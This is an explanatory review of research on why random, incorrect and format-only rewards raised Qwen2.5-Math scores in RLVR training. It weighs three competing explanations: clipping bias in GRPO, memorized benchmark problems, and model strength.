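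The improvement in physics is harder to attribute to format. The untrained model scores 11.2% with the best single example in its prompt, and training on either of the large mathematics datasets leaves it below 13%, but training on the DNA problem raises it to 20.6%. However, the main comparison has no format-only reward to test whether format explains the gain. Li and colleagues report that the approach also works with other models, but all the figures above come from a Qwen2.5 base model.

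## Training on random and wrong rewards

Wang and colleagues found that training with a wrong stored answer still produced much of the gain. But their training objective included an entropy term, which can raise scores without any reward. Shao and colleagues left out both the entropy term and the KL penalty, so their models could change only in response to rewards. They then made the rewards less and less informative. They posted their preprint in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026 for ICML, a machine learning conference.

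### Five rewards

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, or 1,024 responses in total, as many as in the single-problem runs. Each step included eight weight updates. One run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 | Final score |
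|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | +29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format | it has something inside a LaTeX box | +13.8 | 63.2 |

Before training, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training problem and took the most common answer. The majority-vote run used all of these answers, right or wrong. The incorrect run kept only the problems where the most common answer was wrong, so a correct response earned no reward.

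Differences of a few points between these rewards mean little, because the figures changed by that much between drafts. In May 2025 Nathan Lambert, a co-author, published earlier results in his newsletter, Interconnects. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives gains of 24.6 points for ground truth, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Format rewards were four points ahead of random rewards in that post, but are almost eight points behind in the June preprint.

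Shao and colleagues suggest that incorrect rewards produce a gain partly because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still favours mostly sound reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B once used the right method to convert 999 to base six but got one digit wrong, answering 4323 instead of 4343. The incorrect reward also acts as a format reward, because the program can only match a response that ends in an answer it can extract.

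Neither explanation works for random rewards. Even if most rewarded responses are correct, that doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Most penalized responses would be correct too, and the two effects would cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they think favours whatever the model already does often, though *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this.

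The probability of a reward made little difference to the eventual gain. Shao and colleagues also ran training with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and every run eventually gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500. At 0.001, about one of the 1,024 responses in a step earns a reward. That response gets an advantage of +3.87, the other 15 in its group get −0.26 each, and all responses in the remaining 63 groups get zero. In all of these runs the score fluctuated before it rose, and how long this lasted depended on the probability.

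Most of the other rewards produced their gains within the first 50 steps, but some scores kept changing afterward in ways the final scores don't show. At step 150, the format-trained model scored 71.4% and the randomly rewarded one 65.0%. By step 300, the format-trained model had dropped to 63.2% and the randomly rewarded one had climbed to 70.8%, so which model ranked higher depended on the step at which they were tested.

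On AIME 2024, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10. On the newer AIME 2025, most of the gain from those three rewards disappeared, leaving ground truth clearly ahead. Ten points on AIME is only three problems, but the pattern held for all three rewards. The two exams have the same length and the same kind of answer, so a model that had only learned to present its answers properly should have improved on both. Shao and colleagues suggest that spurious rewards bring out knowledge the model already has, which covers the newer questions less well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attribute such gains to memorized benchmark problems.

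### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the five runs on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models from Meta, and two versions of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training data is public. On the Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly raised the MATH-500 and AMC scores. Random rewards therefore produced large gains mainly on the Qwen2.5-Math models, though the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Math gained only 4.9 points on AMC.

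Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards nearly always left scores flat or lowered them. The OLMo models improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with majority-vote rewards, which are informative because a model's most common answer is right more often than an answer sampled at random. Models from the same family tended to respond alike, and Shao and colleagues conjecture that this is because they share pretraining data.

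They also trained three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Two were Alibaba's Instruct versions of the Qwen models. These barely improved with any reward, including the correct one, much like the Instruct model in Wang and colleagues' single-problem run. The third, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, made small gains with correct rewards.

The single-problem result was also hard to transfer. Shao and colleagues trained ten models on the wind problem. The Qwen models improved strongly, but the others, with few exceptions, did not improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points in the June preprint and 24.4 in an earlier draft. The researchers saw the same split between model families with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on unlabelled test questions and rewards it for agreeing with its own majority answer.

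Shao and colleagues used a different set-up from Wang and colleagues, so this is not quite a failed replication. They used no entropy term, and they gave every model the same problem, although Wang and colleagues had warned that different models may need different ones. The difference in results can be large, as Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in their run, while Wang and colleagues' released checkpoint scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. A better recipe might also have helped the Llama models somewhat, though Wang and colleagues' own recipe did little for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

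Random rewards have also produced large gains outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on synthetic arithmetic problems in some intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2.

### Python that never runs

To find out what was special about the Qwen2.5-Math models, Shao and colleagues read their answers. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500. It could not run the code, so it wrote the output it predicted and continued from there. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning.

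In one question, the model had to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program that applies the distance formula, correctly predicted every digit of the output, 10.816653826391969, and concluded that the answer is $3\sqrt{13}$. The model also wrote code for the base-six conversion, but mispredicted the output. When Shao and colleagues changed 999 to 1000, it wrote the same function and predicted the output correctly.

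The habit depended on the wording of the question. When Shao and colleagues rephrased the base-six problem as a story about counting 999 objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model solved it without code. They conjecture that the model's pretraining data contained many mathematics problems with code-assisted solutions, and that questions phrased like those problems triggered the habit.

The model got 60.9% of its answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of its answers in ordinary language. (The June 2025 preprint also gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%, which is 247 correct out of 500: 198 of the 325 answers with code and 49 of the other 175.) This does not prove that code helps, since the model may have used it on easier problems.

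During training, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% within the first 15 steps for every reward except the random one. With random rewards it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards it later fell as the model became better at solving problems in words.

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 training steps. Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the net gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

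| Reward | MATH-500 at step 150 | Answers with code at step 150 | Problems switched from words to code | Share of net gain from those problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2 | 47% | 72 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 72% | 119 | 50% |
| Incorrect | 73.6 | 86% | 129 | 59% |
| Format | 71.4 | 93% | 152 | 75% |
| Random | 65.0 | 82% | 142 | 82% |

With random rewards, most of the improvement came from the 142 switched problems. The model solved 34 of them before training and 98 afterwards, which accounts for 64 of the 78 problems it gained overall. On the 268 problems where it used code both times, it got slightly worse, from 164 correct to 155. With ground-truth rewards, the largest gain came instead from 103 problems that the model answered in words both times, where the number of correct answers rose from 29 to 91.

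Switching to code cannot fully explain the improvement, even for random rewards. On the 33 problems where the model trained on random rewards kept answering in words rather than code, the number of correct answers rose from 15 to 31.

### Forcing and forbidding code

If code reasoning causes the gains, making the model write code in some other way should also produce them. Shao and colleagues tried the simplest method, making every answer begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows the effect on eight untrained models and how each model used code without being forced.

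| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | MATH-500, usual prompt | MATH-500, forced Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | none | 3.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
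| OLMo2-7B | 0% | none | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, about 70% of its gain from 300 steps of training on random rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model gained 24.2 points. Most of the other models scored lower with the added sentence, and accuracy fell by more than half for the two Llama models, which never write code on their own.

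For Qwen2.5-7B, the sentence seems to do more than make the model write code. The model already used code in 92.2% of its answers. Only about 24 of its 39 answers without code were correct, so even if forcing code had made all of those wrong, the score would have dropped by less than 5 points. It dropped by 19.4 points, so the forced opening must also have harmed answers that would have contained code anyway. OLMo2-7B-SFT's 40.0% accuracy without code is weak evidence because it comes from only ten answers.

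The results for Qwen2.5-7B nevertheless support the broader idea that training shifts a model towards whichever of its existing methods works better. The model was more accurate without code, and training with ground-truth, majority-vote or even incorrect rewards made it use code less. Problems on which it switched from code to words accounted for 93.9% of its average gain, the reverse of what happened in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

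Shao and colleagues also trained models to write code by rewarding any response that contained the word "python", regardless of what else it said. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in over 99% of its answers. The Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little. Because the reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct, the experiment shows that a change of style can raise the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores.

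They next tried to block the habit of reasoning in code by changing three of the rewards so that a response had to meet the original criterion and not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as one would expect if its benefit came through code. The incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 scores by as much as before, though its gains on AMC and AIME shrank. Ground-truth rewards also continued to work. Training can therefore raise these models' scores through code reasoning or, when that is blocked, in other ways.

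Another plausible route is by reducing repetition. The Qwen2.5-Math models get stuck repeating themselves more often than Llama or OLMo models do, and their answers with code often avoid the problem. Shao and colleagues rewarded any response in which no string occurred more than ten times. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but had little or no effect on the other models.

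Forbidding code helped some models that used it badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with both the format reward and the incorrect reward, but when Shao and colleagues added the ban on Python, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect one. A spurious reward that fails on a model outside the Qwen family can therefore succeed after a small change that suits that model's habits.

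### Irrelevant prompts

Much of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not require training. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts, one of which was meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler text followed by the question.

| Prompt | MATH-500 | Answers the program could extract |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from another RLVR project | 63.2 | 85.4% |
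| Sober, from Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-evaluation | 61.6 | 93.1% |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8 | 84.1% |

The filler text beat every sensible prompt and added 19.4 points to the default score. The Spurious Rewards team asks in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, whether this is a feature or a bug. They also caution in the paper that other randomly chosen prompts do not always help, so this one worked by luck and is weak evidence about meaningless text in general.

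Better formatting explains only part of the effect. Among responses with an extractable answer, accuracy was about 63% with the default prompt and about 82% with the filler. The plain "Math Problem:" prompt raised the score even though it made fewer answers extractable.

After 300 steps of random rewards, the model scored 70.8%, only 2.0 points more than the untrained model with Lorem ipsum in front of the question. That difference is within the sampling error of a 500-problem test. Chandak and colleagues had objected to the low starting score in this paper, and the prompt experiment considerably strengthens their objection. Shao and colleagues found that, with the same reward, training brought the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts to similar final scores, so the measured gain on this model depends heavily on how poorly the starting prompt suits it.

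### From Qwen to RLVR in general

The experiments show that correct rewards still matter in RLVR. They gave the highest MATH-500 score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had a clear lead on the newer AIME exam. They also improved OLMo 2, which spurious rewards did not. But many papers had inferred from a higher score on a Qwen model that a training method teaches reasoning, and the results with random rewards undermine that inference. In the ICML abstract, Shao and colleagues write that the large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

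They recommend testing new methods on several model families and using a spurious reward as a control. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) applies such a control to methods that reward a model for being certain of its answers. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, random rewards did about as well as those methods. Without the control, a developer could easily have attributed any improvement to the certainty reward.

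It is unclear how far the result extends to larger training runs. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to the amounts of computing that open-source projects use, where they think RLVR mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Lambert reads the evidence the same way, but expects reinforcement learning to teach new behaviour when developers use far more computing for it. In Interconnects, he guessed that training after pretraining made up 1 to 3% of the total computing for OpenAI's o1 and 10 to 30% for o3. He pointed to the Go and chess systems that learned to play better than any human from reward alone. Those systems show that reinforcement learning can add abilities given a clean reward and enough computing, but a one-day run on eight GPUs cannot show how much computing a language model would need.

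## Competing explanations of the gains from random rewards

Coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, although on average they should not push a model in any direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping rule in GRPO, which they think favours whatever a model already does often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* and Yan and colleagues argue that training brings out benchmark answers the model memorized in pretraining. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, an ICLR 2026 paper, rejects both explanations and argues that random rewards help models that already do well on the training problems.

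### Why the average update is zero

Write $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ for the direction in which the weights must move to make response $o_i$ more likely. Without clipping, GRPO multiplies this direction by the response's advantage $A_i$ and adds up the results. If the reward ignores the response, the average is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

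$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\big] = 0$$

The first line holds because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The coin treats all responses in a group alike, so their advantages have the same average, which must therefore be zero. The third line holds because the coin toss and the response are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages.

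A reward decided by a coin flip carries no information about correctness, even if the coin is biased. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a reward program by the share of wrong answers it accepts, $\rho^+$, and the share of correct answers it rejects, $\rho^-$. These errors scale the learning signal by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. A coin that pays out with probability $\gamma$ accepts a share $\gamma$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $1-\gamma$ of correct ones, so $J$ is zero for any $\gamma$. In one experiment covered by the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though rewards were inverted on 40% of the questions. When rewards were inverted on 50%, which also makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

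Even if the average update is zero, a single run still changes the model. Each step moves the weights in whatever direction the random rewards favour, so the run is a random walk and its score can end up higher or lower. Explaining the gains requires identifying either what gives the walk a direction or why so many directions improve the score.

### How clipping could give the noise a direction

Shao and colleagues make eight updates per step, each on a batch of 128 rollouts. By the later batches, the ratio $\rho$ of current to original probability is outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ for some tokens.

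Outside that range, clipping leaves only the push that moves the token back: that of a negative advantage above $1+\varepsilon$, and of a positive one below $1-\varepsilon$. Let $\mu$ be the average of the advantage when every negative value counts as zero, which is about 0.48 for a fair coin and groups of 16. The negative values must then average $-\mu$, so the expected push on a token is

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ \ \ \,0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

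where $\nabla\rho$ is the direction that raises the token's probability.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability was 0.05 at sampling has limits of 0.04 and 0.06. If earlier updates have raised its probability to 0.07, heads has no effect and tails lowers it, so it falls on average. If earlier updates have lowered it to 0.03, it rises on average. A token that started above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$ has no effective upper limit, because the limit would be greater than 1. For example, a token that started at 0.90 can rise to 0.99 without any average push downwards, but if it falls below its lower limit of 0.72, it is pushed upwards on average.

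Within the clipping limits, the expected update is still zero, so clipping can only act on changes in token probabilities that noise has already caused. It reverses some of the increases for rare tokens but leaves those for very common tokens alone. Shao and colleagues infer that training gradually makes the model favor its existing habits more. One of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habits is code reasoning, which is correlated with correct answers. Clipping creates the same bias in other models, but on this account they have no dominant habit that raises their scores.

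Their measurements fit the first half of this account. Over 300 steps of random rewards, the average probability of the tokens in the model's rollouts rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it. To test whether the score also depends on clipping, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. In one, they deleted the clip function from the code. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that each step had only one update, which leaves every ratio at 1.

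| Version of random-reward training | Updates per step | MATH-500 over several seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clipping | 8 | Consistent gains |
| Clip function deleted | 8 | Large differences between seeds, with some high scores |
| All 1,024 rollouts in one batch | 1 | Stable, no clear gain |
| Only 128 rollouts per step | 1 | Stable, no clear gain |

On average, the versions without clipping did not improve. But the last two are weak controls because they made one update per step instead of eight. The longest of these runs lasted 650 steps, which gave it only as many updates as about 81 steps of standard training. The version without the clip function made the standard number of updates, and some of its seeds reached high scores. Clipping therefore seems to make the gain reliable in this setup, but a model can improve without it.

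Shao and colleagues became more confident between drafts that clipping bias explains the gains from random rewards. In June 2025 they called this a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work, but the ICML abstract presents it as the explanation.

### Other algorithms, and a problem with two choices

If clipping or some other shortcut in GRPO causes the effect, an algorithm without such shortcuts should show no change under random rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the MATH dataset. RLOO uses each response's reward minus the mean reward of the other responses to the same problem,

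$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j,$$

and neither clips nor divides by a standard deviation. REBEL takes pairs of responses and fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference between their rewards. Both follow, exactly or approximately, the direction that improves the expected reward. PPO and GRPO depart from that direction when they clip.

RLOO and REBEL improved the model when given correct rewards but left its score flat when given random ones. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably under random rewards, with GRPO raising it for one random seed and lowering it for another. Oertell and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful when using PPO and GRPO to draw conclusions about reasoning.

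Shao and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for opposite outcomes on the same model. If clipping steadily strengthens code reasoning, and code reasoning raises the score, scores should rise for most seeds. The comparison between algorithms also does not isolate clipping, since they differ in several other ways. It does show that the gain is not a general property of reinforcement learning with random rewards.

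Oertell and colleagues also tested the algorithms without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two options. Both options gave the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which the others descend, did not lead the agent to favour either option, while GRPO shifted it towards whichever option it had been more likely to pick at the start.

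The clipping formula can produce such a bias. Suppose the options start at 0.9 and 0.1. The rare option's limits are 0.08 and 0.12, and beyond either limit the average push is back towards 0.1. But $\nabla\rho$ grows with $\rho$, so the push that lowers the rare option from 0.13 is about 1.7 times as strong as the push that raises it from 0.07. On balance, clipping works against the rare option. Shao and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the bias exists, but a bandit with two options cannot show whether it is large enough to move a benchmark score by 20 points.

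### Memorized benchmark problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, which a team mostly from Fudan University published in July 2025, examines why random rewards work on Qwen models but rarely on Llama. The team considered two possible reasons. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even noisy updates help it, or it might have seen the benchmark problems in pretraining.

To test for contamination, they gave models the first part of each benchmark problem and let them continue it, always taking the most probable token. Qwen2.5-7B was given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from a MATH-500 problem about $2^{24}$ as a perfect power. It completed the problem word for word and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different problem. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

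| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Given only the first 40% of each problem, it reproduced the remaining text exactly for 39.2% of them. Nobody can work out the missing text by reasoning, because it contains numbers and conditions that the visible part does not determine. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen answered 2.0% of the truncated problems correctly, close to Llama's 1.0%.

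This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data. It also fits the AIME results, where spurious rewards helped much more on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one. But a model that has memorized a benchmark can still improve on it for other reasons, so the Fudan team also needed a clean test of the training.

They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions from the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The expressions take between 1 and 20 steps to work out. For training they used 700 problems of five steps and, separately, 700 of ten steps, with 300 held back for validation each time. The answers often run to many decimal places, and a reward of 0 or 1 would almost never pay out, so they used a graded one:

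$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct answer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8586.0004, an answer of 8586 scores almost 1, and an answer of 8500 scores about 0.5.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any gains on five-step problems were small and faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which reward wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Mathematical strength should have helped on uncontaminated problems too, so the team concluded that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500.

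That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The arithmetic problems are new, but they differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They contain no words to interpret, they require long decimal calculations, and the team trained on them directly instead of on competition problems. A habit such as setting a problem up in code may help with competition mathematics and do little for evaluating a long fraction. A better control would use new competition problems of the same kind and difficulty. AIME 2025 is close to such a control, and its results do support the contamination explanation, but it has only 30 problems.

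The Fudan team also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 comes from how the questions are formatted. Alibaba's chat template wraps each question in markers that present it as part of a dialogue. The base model never learned to use these markers, and adding them lowers its score substantially. Training with the template brings the score back to roughly what the untrained model gets without the template. This suggests that training on random rewards partly reverses a drop in score that the evaluation caused by using the template.

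The team's contamination account still relies on clipping. It uses the clipping formula from Shao and colleagues to explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers. Tokens of a memorized answer start with a high probability and have no upper limit. In ten-step arithmetic, a typical token starts at about 0.5, with limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates rarely carry it outside that range. If clipping turned out to be irrelevant, the team would need another explanation for how random rewards bring out memorized answers.

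### Tracing the memorized answers to layers

In January 2026, Yan and colleagues looked for memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the model with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They wanted to find out why the original model did not give the answers if it had already memorized them, and what the training changed.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. When Qwen was trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They call the Qwen pattern the perplexity paradox and interpret it as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer that weakens the model's general grasp of language.

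Yan and colleagues used path patching to locate the shortcut. They ran the untrained model, replaced the internal signals at one layer with those of the trained model, and checked how many correct answers this restored. Replacing the output of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that are thought to store facts, restored more answers than replacing the output of the attention heads. The effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The same procedure restored almost no answers in Llama. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of an answer and that layers 21 onward adapt to the signal.

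They then restored the original MLP weights in parts of the trained model and tested it on questions they classed as leaked, meaning the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Model | MATH-500, leaked questions | Minerva Math, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
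| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500. No reset changed the 70% accuracy on the corresponding LiveMathBench questions. The three layers therefore contribute to the gain but do not account for all of it. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restored the original weights in all the others, accuracy on the Minerva questions was 46%, below the untrained model's 50%.

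Two features of the design weaken the link to memory. First, Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model started getting it right. This assumes the study's conclusion, because a model that had merely stopped repeating itself would also start getting some questions right. The untrained model scored 78% on questions it supposedly gets wrong, which suggests that many of the original failures were due to prompting or chance. Second, they treat Minerva Math as one of their two contaminated benchmarks, partly because its scores changed so much under spurious rewards, but the Fudan team's completion test found almost no sign of contamination in it, with 0.4% of problems completed exactly.

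A later experiment in the paper gives a better idea of how much of the gain depends on the shortcut. Yan and colleagues trained a detector at layer 19 to recognize leaked questions and, whenever it fired, halved the activity of 50 neurons there. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 from LiveMathBench. Halving the activity of a few neurons may not block the shortcut completely, so 19 is probably an underestimate. But the model still answered the other 109 correctly, and the experiment gives no reason to attribute those successes to memory.

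### The case for model strength

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against the clipping explanation with a calculation and new training runs. The team, led from Columbia University, splits the GRPO objective into the value it would have without clipping and the correction that the upper limit adds. Using the learning rate, group size and clip range from Shao and colleagues' experiment, they show that the unclipped part is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction. Clipping was also rare in their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

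The calculation alone cannot rule out clipping, because it compares typical sizes and ignores direction. Under a coin-toss reward, the large part is noise that averages to zero. Over $n$ updates, this noise grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, while a small push that always points the same way grows as $n$. A push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore match the accumulated noise after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates, and a 300-step run makes 2,400. However, the true push could be far smaller, since 17 is a lower bound on the ratio, or its direction could vary.

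The team's stronger evidence comes from training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without, following Shao and colleagues' settings. Performance often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues report. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping. Around step 150, its updates became enormous and its score collapsed. The team concludes that clipping keeps training stable and does not teach the model anything. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, restoring clipping raised scores under noisy rewards by about 6 points, which also fits a stabilizing role.

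The two groups largely agree about what clipping does to a model's confidence. In the Columbia team's runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Shao and colleagues saw token probabilities rise only with clipping. The standard first-order approximation predicts no change in entropy under random rewards, so the Columbia team worked out the next term, which is proportional to the square of the step size. Without clipping, for a choice between two options, entropy falls if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if the probability is higher. Random rewards therefore make an already confident model less confident, and clipping can reverse this.

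But lower entropy does not reliably mean a better score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose. When the team trained it on harder problems from past AIME exams instead of the usual ones, its accuracy fluctuated and gained little over 20 passes through the data. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily at first on the same problems. In the single-problem experiments, a term that raises entropy also raised scores. If growing confidence caused the gains, it would be hard to explain why scores can also rise when outputs become more varied.

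In place of clipping and memory, the team offers a model of what they call reward misalignment. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses to a problem are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct responses a combined reward, measured from the group mean, of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. Coin tosses give them some other amount. The shortfall, which the team calls damage and writes as $\Delta$, has

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

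In a group of 16 responses with 8 correct, the expected damage is 4 and its variance is 1. With 14 correct, these fall to 1.75 and 0.44. A model that already solves most of its training problems therefore loses less from random rewards, and its scores should fluctuate less. The team also proves that, as the share of correct responses rises beyond half, less of the damage comes from cases where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones.

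This accounts for smoother training in strong models, which have less to lose from random rewards, but it doesn't obviously explain why they improve. The expected damage exactly equals what accurate rewards would have given, so on average correct responses gain nothing, however many there are. The expected damage is the same with 2 correct responses out of 16 as with 14.

The gains outside the Qwen family are the paper's most useful evidence. With clipping on and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains. The team concludes that contamination does not explain the gains, since the smaller Qwen model is probably contaminated too. But they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama model that R1-Distill-Llama-8B is based on and the model it was distilled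 from. The smaller Qwen model may have memorized less. Yan and colleagues found weaker signs of memorization in it, and Shao and colleagues got it to improve on MATH-500, though more slowly. Models trained to imitate R1 also write long solutions, so part of the Llama gain may come from finishing more of them within the limit.

### The three explanations against the same findings

Each account deals well with the results that prompted it. They differ more on the rest of the evidence.

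| Finding | Clipping | Memorized answers | Model strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama and OLMo 2 models rarely gain | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Gains on AIME 2024 mostly vanish on AIME 2025 | Does not explain | Fits | Does not explain |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B can gain without clipping | Conflicts | Needs another mechanism | Fits |
| GRPO raises the score on one seed and lowers it on another | Conflicts | Does not explain | Partly fits |
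| R1-Distill-Llama-8B gains | Possible | Possible | Fits |
| Qwen's Instruct models barely gain | Possible | Possible | Conflicts |
| Some OLMo 2 checkpoints gain on synthetic arithmetic | Possible | Conflicts | Unclear |

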